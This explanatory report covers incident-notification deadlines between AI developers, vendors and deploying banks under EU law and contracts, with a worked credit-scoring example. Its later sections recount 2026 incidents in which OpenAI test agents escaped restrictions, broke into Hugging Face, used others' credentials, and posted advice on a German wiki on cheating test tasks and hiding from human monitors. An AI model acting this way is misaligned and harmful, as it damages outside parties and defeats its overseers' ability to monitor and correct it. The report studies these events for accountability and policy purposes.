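Late notice rarely costs the supplier much. Anthropic's commercial terms generally limit each side's liability to the fees paid in the previous 12 months and exclude indirect losses such as lost revenue. A vendor that pays $20,000 a year could recover no more than that, even if it lost its largest customer because of a late notice. OpenAI's supplier terms, by contrast, require a supplier whose own security failure caused the incident to reimburse costs such as legally required notices and call centres, although the contract may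 cap the amount. A small vendor probably can't negotiate a higher cap with a large developer, but it might get the right to end the contract without penalty after a missed deadline.

Schnurr recommends that agreements set out how to resolve failures, such as a supplier that can't or won't provide the information. He also warns that voluntary cooperation may break down after a serious incident, when the companies need it most, so he wants regulators to consider mechanisms beyond contracts. A practical clause would name a senior manager on each side whom the other can call if a deadline passes, and allow the customer to tell the authority that it is still waiting for the supplier.

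### Working out the number of hours

A company can set the notice period by working back from the shortest legal deadline downstream and the harm that a delay would allow.

For the legal limit, let *D* be the number of hours the law allows, and *R* the hours the last company needs to assess the incident and write its report. If the chain has *k* links and *Nᵢ* is the notice period for link *i*, then

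N₁ + N₂ + … + Nₖ ≤ D − R

Suppose the bank plans cautiously and counts its 72 hours under the GDPR from when the developer becomes aware of a breach. The bank needs 24 hours for its own work, which leaves 48 for the developer to tell the vendor and the vendor to tell the bank. If the developer takes the 48 hours that Anthropic allows itself, the vendor has no time left. Limits of 24 hours for the developer and 12 for the vendor would leave 12 hours to spare. Counting this way protects the bank if an authority follows the Irish reasoning in the Twitter case.

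Some deadlines start only when the customer becomes aware of the incident. In those cases, a supplier's slow answers to questions do more damage than a slow first notice. Once a bank knows of an incident that may be major under DORA, it normally has at most 24 hours to file, so a supplier's promise to answer questions within two working days is too slow. The contract therefore needs a second, shorter period for urgent questions, perhaps four hours.

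The harm limit can be much tighter. If a fault harms *h* people an hour and the customer can stop it as soon as it is notified, a notice period of *N* hours allows up to *h* × *N* people to be harmed. Suppose a hospital's ward alarm misses one deteriorating patient every 12 hours after an update. A 48-hour notice period would allow four missed patients at that hospital and 200 across 50 similar hospitals. The supplier of such a product should telephone within an hour or so, without waiting to find the cause.

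A longer delay is acceptable for the hiring tool. If it ranks 200 applicants a day, a 48-hour delay affects 400 applicants, but the bank can rank them again if it learns of the problem before sending rejections. The acceptable delay depends on the time between a ranking and a decision that is hard to reverse. If the bank sends rejections three days after ranking, a notice within 24 hours leaves two days to stop them.

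The contract should use the shorter of the two results. It could set a deadline of one hour for incidents that endanger life and 24 hours for all others, because staffing a phone line around the clock is expensive.

### What the first notice should contain

The first notice should give the customer enough information to decide what to switch off, what to save and whether its own legal deadlines have started, but it doesn't have to explain the failure.

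| In the first notice | Can follow later |
|---|---|
| The model or product version, named as it appears in customers' logs | The root cause |
| When the problem began and ended, or that it is continuing, with the time zone | The exact change that introduced it |
| Which customers, regions and functions it affects | Final numbers of people and records |
| What the supplier has confirmed and what it only suspects | A full assessment of the consequences |
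| What the supplier has done so far, and what the customer should do now | The permanent fix |
| When the supplier became aware, and which authorities it has told | Who was at fault and who will pay |
| The time of the next update and a person to call | The final report |

The four suppliers' public terms cover parts of this. Google Cloud describes the affected customer resources, the measures it has taken and those it recommends, gives a contact point, and sends missing details later. Microsoft gives the approximate impact on users and, if it is still investigating, says when it will send its next messages. Anthropic includes the approximate numbers of people and records where reasonably possible. None of them promises to name the model version, which is the first thing a vendor needs to know after a faulty update, though it may matter little after a theft of files.

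Google also doesn't have to examine a customer's data to find out which laws apply to the data. The bank can't expect a host to notice that the stolen files included health details in CVs, so it should keep its own list of what it sends to each supplier.

Schnurr suggests that suppliers also share incidents in other AI systems that use the same model or component. A one-line note that two other customers have seen the same age bias could save the vendor a week of testing, and the supplier doesn't need to name those customers.

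The time of the next update usually gets too little attention. A supplier that promises an update at 18:00 should send one then, even if it has nothing new to report. Otherwise its customers will call, and the staff who answer may be the ones trying to fix the problem.

### Legal privilege and confidentiality

Lawyers often delay notices because they worry that customers will use them in court. In many countries, legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers. Companies sometimes have lawyers commission the technical investigation so that privilege also covers the findings. Sharing those findings with customers can end the protection.

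Legal privilege generally doesn't cover underlying facts such as the model version and the affected period, even when they appear in a privileged document. It is therefore a weak reason to withhold a first notice. Privilege matters more for the root-cause report, but it may not protect that either. In 2020, a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give a security firm's report on its data breach to the people suing it, partly because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway. A supplier can write a factual account for customers and authorities and keep its legal analysis in a separate document.

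Anthropic, Google Cloud and Microsoft all specify that a notice is not an admission of fault. The customer gives up little by agreeing to such a clause, and the supplier's lawyers have one less reason to delay. The clause doesn't bind outsiders such as rejected applicants or regulators, who can still use the facts in the notice.

Confidentiality clauses can prevent a company from passing an incident warning on to its customers. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, a company that receives confidential information can share it only with its employees, agents and advisers, unless a law or an order requires disclosure. If the developer marks an incident notice as confidential, the vendor can still tell the bank about a personal-data breach, because the GDPR requires it to. But the vendor may have no legal duty to warn the bank about a faulty update, so it could break the contract by doing so.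 The contract should expressly allow each company to share incident notices with affected customers, authorities and insurers.

The AI Act doesn't settle how much a supplier can keep secret. Article 25's paragraph on trade secrets refers to the duties of a system's original provider and of product manufacturers, but not to the supplier agreements under Article 25(4). For those, Schnurr relies on a recital, part of the law's non-binding introduction, which says that sharing should not compromise trade secrets. He proposes that suppliers publish general facts, send more sensitive ones directly to the customer, and give the most sensitive to an authority or a trusted third party that could check them. An outside auditor could, for example, confirm that a developer had fixed a flaw without showing the vendor how the attack worked. Outside checks suit evidence gathered after an incident, but they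 would only slow down the first notice.

### Flaws that have no fix yet

Security researchers and software makers often agree to an embargo, during which nobody publishes a flaw while the maker prepares a fix. If a developer tells 5,000 vendors how to bypass a model's safeguards, one of them will probably leak it. The developer therefore has good reason to withhold the method of attack, but rarely to withhold all notice. It can tell vendors to disable file uploads until Thursday without explaining how a malicious file takes control of the model. A careful attacker might still guess something about the flaw from this advice, so the developer has to weigh that risk against the harm to customers who keep using the feature.

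An embargo between companies doesn't pause legal deadlines. A vendor that learns under embargo that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must still send the early warning required by the Cyber Resilience Act within 24 hours. The embargo agreement should therefore allow reports to authorities. It should also set an end date, and end sooner if attackers start using the flaw, because secrecy then mostly keeps the information from people who need to defend themselves.

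### Open-weight models and users without a contract

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to download. The developer usually doesn't know who uses the model, and the standard licence typically offers no warranty or promise of notice. Article 25(4) covers open general-purpose models, but under Schnurr's proposal a developer would have no duty to help a vendor without a direct contract concerning the vendor's high-risk system. A developer whose only link to the vendor is a public download probably wouldn't have such a contract.

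If a vendor downloads the model, the files on its servers don't change unless it replaces them. The vendor therefore can't receive a faulty update overnight or lose the old version during an investigation, but it also can't receive an automatic fix. If the developer discovers a hidden backdoor in the model, it can publish a warning and remove the files from its site, but every existing copy will keep running.

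The vendor then has to look for warnings itself. It should record the exact model version it downloaded, follow the developer's public advisories and run its own tests. The bank can require this in its contract and start the vendor's notice period when a warning appears in an agreed public channel, rather than when the vendor reads it. A company that hosts the model or sells support for it might also agree to pass on warnings, but a standard hosting contract may cover only breaches of the host's own systems.

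Schnurr suggests an industry-run database or information hub for AI incidents, similar to those in aviation and cybersecurity. It would need a standard reporting format and safeguards for trade secrets, security and competition law. He notes that existing AI incident databases rely largely on reports from users. An industry hub would be most useful to companies that have no contract with the developer. But developers would have to post their own incidents within hours for it to work as a warning system, and the proposal doesn't set a deadline for posting.

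## A worked example with dates and hours

In the invented example below, one failure goes through the whole chain of model developer, vendor and deployer. It takes place in January 2028, a month after the AI Act's high-risk rules start to apply to uses such as credit scoring.

### The failure

A vendor sells an online credit-scoring system that runs on a developer's general-purpose model. A bank in the EU uses it to score about 500 loan applications a day, weekends included. Applicants upload payslips, bank statements and copies of their identity cards.

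On Friday 7 January at 09:00, the vendor's system switches to an updated version of the model. The new version scores people from certain districts too low, and the bank refuses many of them. The new version also mixes up files, so some applicants see other people's documents. On Monday 10 January at 09:00, the developer's engineers find both faults in stored requests from the vendor. The old version is still available, but the vendor has to switch back to it.

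The dates depend on some assumptions:

- The vendor first sold the system in mid-December 2027, so the exemption for older systems doesn't apply.
- The bank is the controller of the applicants' data, the vendor is its processor and the developer is a sub-processor.
- The developer's model has systemic risk, and the developer has signed the Code of Practice.
- Each message makes the recipient reasonably certain of what happened, so nobody needs time to investigate first.
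- All times are the bank's local time, and there are no public holidays in the period.

### From hours to dates

In the prompt version, each supplier passes the news on after 24 hours. The vendor hears on Tuesday and the bank on Wednesday. In the slow version each supplier takes 72 hours, so the vendor hears on Thursday and the bank on Sunday. The bank then has 72 hours to report the data breach:

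- Prompt: 24 + 24 + 72 = 120 hours, ending on Saturday 15 January at 09:00
- Slow: 72 + 72 + 72 = 216 hours, ending on Wednesday 19 January at 09:00

Under the counting rules in the Council's *Regulation (EEC, Euratom) No 1182/71* (1971), both deadlines move to 10:00, but the first still falls on Saturday. The EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) refer to this regulation for the 72-hour limit.

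The regulation covers EU legislation but not private contracts, so the suppliers' 24 and 72 hours are counted to the minute unless their contracts set a different rule. The table counts the 24 hours in the draft guidance on Article 73 the same way, since guidance isn't legislation. For DORA, it assumes that the bank classifies the incident as major at 15:00 on the day it hears of it, files its first report at 19:30 and sends its second on the last permitted day.

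| Trigger | Sender | Recipient | Due, prompt version | Due, slow version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer finds the faults (contract) | Developer | Vendor | Tue 11 Jan, 09:00 | Thu 13 Jan, 09:00 |
| Vendor hears from the developer (contract) | Vendor | Bank | Wed 12 Jan, 09:00 | Sun 16 Jan, 09:00 |
| Bank classifies the incident as major (DORA, first report) | Bank | Financial supervisor | Wed 12 Jan, 20:00 | Sun 16 Jan, 20:00 |
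| Bank identifies a serious incident (AI Act, Article 26(5)) | Bank | Vendor, then market surveillance authority | Thu 13 Jan, 09:00 | Mon 17 Jan, 09:00 |
| Vendor is aware of a serious incident that is a widespread infringement (Article 73) | Vendor | Market surveillance authority in each country affected | Thu 13 Jan, end of day | Mon 17 Jan, end of day |
| Bank is aware of the data breach (GDPR) | Bank | Data-protection authority | Sat 15 Jan, 10:00 | Wed 19 Jan, 10:00 |
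| Bank files its first DORA report (second report) | Bank | Financial supervisor | Sat 15 Jan, 20:00 | Wed 19 Jan, 20:00 |
| Bank finds a high risk to applicants (GDPR) | Bank | Applicants whose documents others saw | Without undue delay | Without undue delay |
| Developer is aware that its model led to a serious incident (Code of Practice) | Developer | AI Office | Tue 25 Jan, end of day | Tue 25 Jan, end of day |
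| Vendor is aware of a serious incident that isn't widespread (Article 73) | Vendor | Market surveillance authority | Wed 26 Jan, end of day | Fri 28 Jan, end of day |
| Bank files its second DORA report (final report) | Bank | Financial supervisor | Tue 15 Feb, end of day | Mon 21 Feb, noon |

### The bank's reports

The bank can classify the incident quickly because the incident already meets the thresholds in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024). Lending is a supervised financial service, so the incident affects a critical service. Because nobody broke in, the incident must also meet two further thresholds.

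One threshold is a duration of more than 24 hours, counted from the start of the incident. The incident passed it on Saturday 8 January, four days before the bank hears of the incident even in the prompt version. Another threshold is a loss of confidentiality that affects the bank's ability to meet its regulatory requirements. Showing people's identity cards to strangers would probably qualify.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) requires the first DORA report to give the origin of the incident only "where available", so the bank doesn't have to wait for the developer's root-cause analysis. It must send the second report even if nothing has changed, and include information about its reports to other authorities. If it can't meet a deadline, it must tell the supervisor before the deadline passes and explain why.

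In the slow version, the bank hears of the incident on a Sunday morning and has to file that evening, because banks get no extra time at weekends for the first two reports. They do get extra time for the final report, which is due a month after the second. That month ends on Saturday 19 February, so the bank has until noon on Monday. If the bank later updates the second report, for example when normal service resumes, the month restarts from the update.

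The bank also has to assess the risk to the applicants whose documents leaked. A stranger with someone's identity card, payslip and bank statement could try to borrow money in that person's name, so the risk is probably high. The bank can warn these applicants before it knows exactly how many were affected.

No rule in the table requires a notice to the applicants the bank wrongly refused, unless their documents also leaked. If the vendor switches back as soon as it hears of the fault, the faulty version scores about 2,000 applications when notification is prompt and 3,000 when it is slow. The bank would have to score these applications again and contact the people it should have accepted.

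### The vendor's and the developer's reports

The *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* gives an example very close to this worked example, in which a model uses postcodes and refuses loans to applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods. It also counts a loan refused because of a wrong score as indirect harm. If the districts in this worked example also have mostly minority populations, the vendor should treat the refusals as a serious incident.

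The draft suggests that DORA can limit Article 73 reports on credit-scoring systems to infringements of fundamental rights. The wording is odd because it refers to AI systems that "are considered financial entities", and a system can't be a company. The limit makes no difference here, though, because the refusals infringe fundamental rights.

The vendor has two days to report if the infringement is widespread and fifteen if it isn't. If the bank lends only in its own country, its refusals alone are unlikely to make the infringement widespread. If the update has also skewed scores for lenders in two other member states, the infringement probably is widespread. The bank can't see other lenders' scores, but the vendor can check its own records.

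In the slow version, the vendor hears about the incident on a Thursday. The two-day period would cover Friday and Saturday, but it can't end on a Saturday, so it runs to the end of Monday.

These dates are only outer limits. The developer's message identifies the update as the cause, so the vendor has to report immediately. It must also inform the authority before it switches back to the old version. A careful vendor would therefore send a short first report on the day it receives that message.

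If the vendor does this in the slow version, the authority hears on Thursday and the bank on Sunday. The vendor would find it hard to explain why it told the authority three days before it told its customer. Under Article 74(6) of the AI Act, the market surveillance authority for AI that banks use in lending is normally the national financial supervisor. That supervisor may therefore receive the vendor's report and both of the bank's reports, and can compare their dates.

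The developer's report to the AI Office is due on the same date in both versions because the deadline depends on the developer's own knowledge. The developer could argue for a later date, since the stored requests showed low scores but not refused loans. It doesn't have to report to California, New York or Illinois, because nothing here resembles a critical safety incident.

### A slow chain without a clear breach

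In the slow version, the data-protection authority may not hear of the leak until nine days after the developer found it, yet no company has clearly missed a deadline. If both contracts allow 72 hours, each supplier has kept to its contract, and the bank has filed within its legal limit. Such terms are plausible, given Microsoft's 72-hour limit for Azure.

The bank uses 72 hours in both versions. The suppliers use 48 of the 120 hours in the prompt version and 144 of the 216 hours in the slow version. Cutting the bank's limit to 48 hours would only reduce the slow version's total to 192 hours. If a cloud host between the developer and the vendor also took 72 hours, the total would rise to 288 hours, and the filing would be due on Saturday 22 January. If the developer warned the bank directly after 72 hours, the total would fall to 144 hours, but the developer may not know that the bank exists.

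The suppliers could still have broken the GDPR's rule against undue delay, whatever their contracts allow. The EDPB recommends that processors notify promptly and supply further details in phases. Waiting three days to report a confirmed leak of identity cards is hard to defend under that recommendation, though undue delay is harder to prove than a missed fixed deadline.

The bank isn't entirely safe either. If its process for passing on news is ineffective, a regulator that follows the Twitter decision might count from the vendor's knowledge or, on a further extension of that reasoning, from the developer's:

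| When the 72 hours start | Deadline, prompt version | Deadline, slow version |
|---|---|---|
| The bank hears | Sat 15 Jan, 10:00 | Wed 19 Jan, 10:00 |
| The vendor hears | Fri 14 Jan, 10:00 | Sun 16 Jan, 10:00 |
| The developer finds the leak | Thu 13 Jan, 10:00 | Thu 13 Jan, 10:00 |

In the slow version, the bank would have one hour to file after it hears of the incident if the clock starts when the vendor knows, and would already be almost three days late if it starts when the developer knows. In the prompt version, the bank would have at least 25 hours under any of these readings, which is enough for a short first filing. The bank agreed to the 72-hour terms, so it would be in a weak position to argue that its process was effective. It can name the supplier at fault in its filing, as the EDPB suggests, which would also help the authority connect the incident with filings from the vendor's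 other customers.

### Changing one fact at a time

Each column of the next table changes one fact in the prompt version. "Same" means the same sender and date as in the first column.

| Notice | Original | Bank notices first | Bank has fine-tuned and rebranded the system | Vendor doesn't answer the bank for 24 hours | Documents never leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between developer and vendor | Developer, 11 Jan | Vendor, 12 Jan | Same | Same | Only if the contract covers faulty updates |
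| Between vendor and bank | Vendor, 12 Jan | Bank, 11 Jan | Same | Same | No fixed number of hours |
| First DORA report | 12 Jan | 10 Jan | Same | Same | Probably none |
| GDPR report to the authority | 15 Jan | 13 Jan | Same | Same | None |
| GDPR notice to applicants | Without undue delay | Starts earlier | Same | Same | None |
| Deployer's notice to the AI authority | 13 Jan | 11 Jan | Probably merges with the provider's report | Same | Same, once the bank knows |
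| Article 73, ordinary | Vendor, 26 Jan | Same, or 25 Jan | Bank, 27 Jan | Vendor, 26 Jan, and bank, 27 Jan | Same, if the vendor knows |
| Article 73, widespread | Vendor, 13 Jan | Same, or 12 Jan | Bank, 14 Jan, if its own system meets the test | Vendor, 13 Jan, and bank, 14 Jan | Same, if the vendor knows |
| Developer's report to the AI Office | 25 Jan | 27 Jan | Same | Same | Same |

**The bank notices first.** Suppose a loan officer finds both faults on Monday 10 January at 09:00, before the developer notices either. The bank's filings no longer depend on its suppliers. Its GDPR deadline is two days earlier than in the prompt version and six days earlier than in the slow one, but it has to file without knowing the cause.

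The developer is now the last to learn of the faults. If the vendor takes 72 hours to tell it, the developer finds out on Friday 14 January, and the developer's other customers may use the faulty version until then. The alternative dates for the vendor's report apply if an authority counts the bank's awareness under Article 73.

If the bank has fine-tuned and rebranded the system, it becomes the provider and has to file the Article 73 report. Its deadline runs from Wednesday, when it hears of the incident. If the fine-tuning was a substantial modification, the bank can't leave the provider's duties with the vendor by contract.

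The bank no longer has a separate provider to notify, but it is still a deployer, and the draft guidance doesn't address whether the bank owes the authority a separate notice within 24 hours. One short report by Thursday morning would cover both duties. The two-day limit is less likely to apply to the bank, because only its own applicants use its version. The vendor may still have to report the original system for its other customers.

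The vendor must also help the bank investigate. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council set the same fines for breaching this duty as for breaching Article 25(4).

This column assumes that the bank's fine-tuned model received the update. Such models often stay on the version they started from, and if this one did, the bank's applicants might never have had a problem.

**The vendor doesn't answer for 24 hours.** The vendor has warned the bank but doesn't reply to the bank's own notice. If the bank sent that notice at 09:00 on Thursday, the last permitted moment, it takes on the provider's duties at 09:00 on Friday, 15 hours before the two-day limit ends.

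The bank doesn't know whether other lenders have the same problem, so it can't tell whether its report is due on 14 or 27 January. It should use the earlier date. The draft doesn't release the vendor from its own duty, so the authority may receive two reports on the same incident.

**If the documents had never leaked**, no GDPR notices would be required, because a wrong score isn't a personal-data breach. The DORA reports probably wouldn't be required either. DORA defines an incident as something that compromises the security of network and information systems, and a model that scores people badly probably doesn't do that, even though the problem could meet the thresholds for duration and for costs above €100,000, which include compensation and legal advice.

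The Article 73 duty remains, but the vendor may not know that it has anything to report. Under public terms like those of the four suppliers discussed earlier, the developer could find the scoring fault on 10 January and tell no customer. Once the vendor knows, Article 20 of the AI Act requires it to inform deployers when it corrects a system that doesn't comply with the Act, but again sets no deadline in hours.

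Suppose the bank's staff spot the pattern six weeks later, on Monday 21 February, and tell the vendor the next morning. The vendor's fifteen days would end on 8 March. By the time the vendor heard and switched back, the faulty version would have scored about 23,000 applications.

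## Who told whom in the OpenAI incidents of 2026

In the worked example, every company has a contract with the next one in the chain and knows whom to warn. But in a real incident in July 2026, OpenAI models under internal test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage, so Hugging Face was not a customer for it, and a notice period in OpenAI's customer contracts would not have helped.

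### From the first warning sign to the notice

Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the start of the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees signs of agents escaping their restrictions | About −46 |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a cybersecurity test, which they allow to continue | −14 |
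| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident over damage to an internal service | −6 |
| 6 July | OpenAI reports a software flaw to JFrog, which makes the software behind that service | −5 |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | −4 |
| 11 July | The intrusion into Hugging Face begins | 0 |
| 13 July | The intrusion ends | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who is responsible | 5 |
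| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer | 6 |
| 19 July | A security alert starts OpenAI's investigation | 8 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the link and tells Hugging Face | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly | 10 |
| 28 July | OpenAI is still notifying other services | 17 |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | 46 |

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face nine days after the intrusion began and seven days after it ended. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relies on a Wall Street Journal report, gives the gap as roughly ten days, but that is the time until OpenAI's public statement.

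Eight of the nine days passed before the alert on 19 July. OpenAI then took about a day to investigate, find the link and tell Hugging Face. A legal deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident would have covered only that last day, so even a very strict one would hardly have made the notice earlier. Better detection would have helped more, since OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

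Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also missed several earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent reaching the internet without permission and using an improvised message board where agents left notes for each other. On 27 June, on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop a test that had caused an alert. By 5 July, agents had taken administrator control of the internal service, and OpenAI took it offline. The leaders of that response still didn't know about the message board that colleagues had seen about 40 days earlier.

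OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August, and they differ on how much these warnings mattered. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they "should have". An authority trying to establish when OpenAI ought to have known would probably quote the second.

On 26 May, OpenAI's agents used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion. But if someone had investigated at the time and told Hugging Face, the company would have had more than six weeks before the intrusion to look for similar activity.

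Outside investigators haven't checked the order of these notices. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the models' behaviour, but only between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period includes none of the notices, since OpenAI notified JFrog on 6 July and Hugging Face published its notice on 16 July. The warnings of May and June also fall outside it.

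### How the two companies found the link

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and published what it knew before it had identified the intruder, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its public notice came three days after the intrusion ended and five days before OpenAI's.

Hugging Face's first notice described access to limited internal datasets and service credentials, while the company was still assessing the effects on its customers. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, considers this the right level of certainty for a first notice. A fuller account followed eleven days later, on 27 July, and Hugging Face afterwards corrected its statements about how long the intrusion lasted and which third parties were involved. This sequence resembled the staged reports in EU law. If Hugging Face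 had waited to send its first notice until every detail was correct, its users would have waited at least two weeks.

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data, not yet knowing that its own models were responsible. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its response. While investigating, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

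Each company needed the other's evidence to make sense of its own. They might have found the link on 17 July if they had compared technical traces then, although Hugging Face may not have identified the server name by that date. A customer that asks a breached supplier "is our data affected?" should also ask whether any of its systems appear in the supplier's logs. Asking takes little effort, and in this case it could have saved three days.

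### Notices to the other companies

JFrog received the quickest notice, one day after OpenAI opened its security incident. If the same thing happened now, JFrog might have to report the flaw under the Cyber Resilience Act, though it isn't clear whether an AI agent that nobody told to attack counts as a malicious actor.

Notice to other services took longer. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) updated its public statement to disclose that its models had also used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more during other tests. The models only read data in two of the four accounts, used a third to store data, and used the fourth to relay traffic and prepare files. At the time of the update, OpenAI was still notifying the services' owners. The models had started using one of the accounts on 9 July, 19 days earlier, though OpenAI may have notified that service before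 the update.

OpenAI promised to notify the owners of the services, but the accounts belonged to the services' users, who have to wait for the services to pass the news on. The agents also broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform. Modal confirmed that its platform was intact, so the victim was the customer. Hugging Face later described whoever had set up the application as an unknown third party. OpenAI could notify Modal, but it may not have known whom else to notify.

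In its public statement on 21 July, OpenAI called the more capable model "pre-release". A week later it corrected this, saying the model was an internal prototype it had never intended to release. The difference matters legally under the EU rules described below.

### The German wiki

DseWiki is a largely dormant German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI's agents used it as a message board to share ways of cheating on their test tasks and of hiding their activity from human monitors. Nightingale, a group of outside researchers, counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents.

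The dates of the edits come from Nightingale's report, as tbreak (2026) and Business Today (2026) relate them.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the first successful edit |
|---|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents first try to edit a group of German wikis | −13 |
| 24 May | They succeed | 0 |
| 2 June | DseWiki's moderator notices spam | 9 |
| 22 June | The edits stop | 29 |
| Late August | Outside researchers discover what happened | About 90 or more |
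| 4 September | Reuters reports it, and OpenAI then confirms it | 103 |
| 7 September | The European Commission confirms that it has received a report | 106 |
| 16 September | OpenAI publishes a disclosure framework | 115 |

OpenAI's statement didn't give the date on which the company found out. Nightingale found that the edits stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers infer that OpenAI's staff discovered the agents and shut them down. If so, the company knew by about 22 June, 74 days before the public did. The inference is plausible, but a visitor log can't show what the visitor understood. Employees told Reuters only that they had known for weeks.

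The moderator spent at least a few minutes every evening for six weeks deleting pages one by one. When the agents noticed the deletions, they created backup pages. The clean-up continued for five weeks after the last edit. With early notice from OpenAI, the moderator could have avoided much of this work by closing the site to new edits and waiting for OpenAI to stop the agents.

About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", which gave the moderator a clue to the source of the edits. But anyone can choose such a name, and to notify the company, a volunteer would have needed an OpenAI address that accepted reports of this kind.

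DseWiki was probably not the only site, since Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that agents had reached 12 more. Researchers think these agents were not the ones that attacked Hugging Face, because they had permission to use the web and didn't need to escape. A security team that looks for escapes could easily overlook them.

### OpenAI's explanation and its disclosure framework

OpenAI treated the wiki as a case of misalignment, meaning its models had failed to follow human intentions, and considered the activity similar to behaviour it had already described in its research. It had handled the Hugging Face case as a security incident, with the usual steps for informing those affected. A spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki was unrelated to that incident and wouldn't have belonged in a report on it.

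Some employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet while OpenAI dealt with the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees or discouraged an investigation. These statements don't fully contradict each other, since the employees spoke of executives and the denial concerns lawyers.

One incident gave intruders access to another company's private data, and the other filled an old public wiki with unwanted pages. Most companies would give the first to their security team. But a label such as "research finding" also determines who hears about an event. Researchers who study odd behaviour in models may not ask whether anyone outside the company needs a warning, just as Twitter's security team set aside a bug that looked like a privacy problem. The wiki had a moderator who needed to know about the incident, regardless of how OpenAI labelled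 it.

OpenAI also argued that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026) points out that OpenAI had signed one, the EU's Code of Practice, but agrees that the wiki incident doesn't fit the code's categories cleanly.

OpenAI published the promised framework on 16 September, twelve days after the Reuters report. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers how the company will track, investigate and disclose misaligned behaviour. OpenAI released six reports alongside it on behaviour from the previous six months. According to ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026), an agent in one case uploaded files to the internet without asking the user. In another, an unreleased model wrote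 instructions into its own notes to disregard its normal constraints.

Reports that look back over six months help researchers but can come far too late for someone whose website or files are involved. The framework is also voluntary. Lian Jye Su, an analyst quoted by ABC News, called it "a step in the right direction" that other developers might copy, but noted that the process remains internal.

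OpenAI's plan for internal incident response is more relevant to urgent notices. When its monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The plan will also specify who decides whether to notify affected outsiders "where appropriate", but it sets no deadline for telling them. Given the 30-minute limit for internal decisions, OpenAI could reasonably give staff a day to decide whom to warn.

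### Why US state law may not have required a report

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubt that SB 53, the only state law then in force, covered the Hugging Face intrusion. They also doubt that the New York and Illinois laws would cover it. The incident didn't injure anyone, so the only category left was a model that deceives its developer, and the incident had to meet all three of that category's conditions. They wrote in July, before OpenAI's detailed accounts appeared.

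| Condition | Arnold and Llerena's assessment | What OpenAI published in August |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer | Possible, but the models may simply have used every means available | Agents communicated through unauthorised channels, and some recognised that their actions were probably unauthorised |
| This happened outside a test designed to elicit it | Arguably met, because the test wasn't designed to produce an attack on a real company | OpenAI describes the actions as unintended |
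| It showed a materially increased catastrophic risk | Hardest to meet, given the limited financial loss and lack of injuries | OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" about possible loss of control |

The August accounts somewhat strengthen the case for a duty to report, especially on catastrophic risk. It would be awkward for OpenAI to tell the public that the incident was a warning shot for the world and tell California that it showed no increase in risk. But a company can warn of future danger without conceding a catastrophic risk as the statute defines it. The evidence on deception is also mixed, because an agent can knowingly break the rules without trying to mislead anyone.

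Whether the law applied makes little practical difference for Hugging Face. If it applied, the 15-day deadline, counted from 20 July, was 4 August. OpenAI's public statement of 21 July already contained more than the state requires in a report.

The law's limits matter more for the wiki, which OpenAI didn't announce on its own. Agents on the wiki shared advice on hiding from human monitors, so the case for deception is arguably stronger than in the Hugging Face incident. But a wiki full of test answers is weak evidence of catastrophic risk. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover these events.

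### Why the EU rules may cover one incident and not the next

Bastians and Herbosch write that OpenAI also told the AI Office about the Hugging Face intrusion. They argue that the AI Act required a report in that case but might not require one in future cases.

Whether OpenAI reported on time depends on how the incident is classified and the date from which the days are counted. The Code of Practice allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Counted from Monday 20 July, that period ended on Saturday 25 July, or on Monday 27 July if the EU's weekend rules apply to the Code. If the intrusion counted only as serious harm to property or an infringement of fundamental rights, OpenAI had 15 days, until 4 August.

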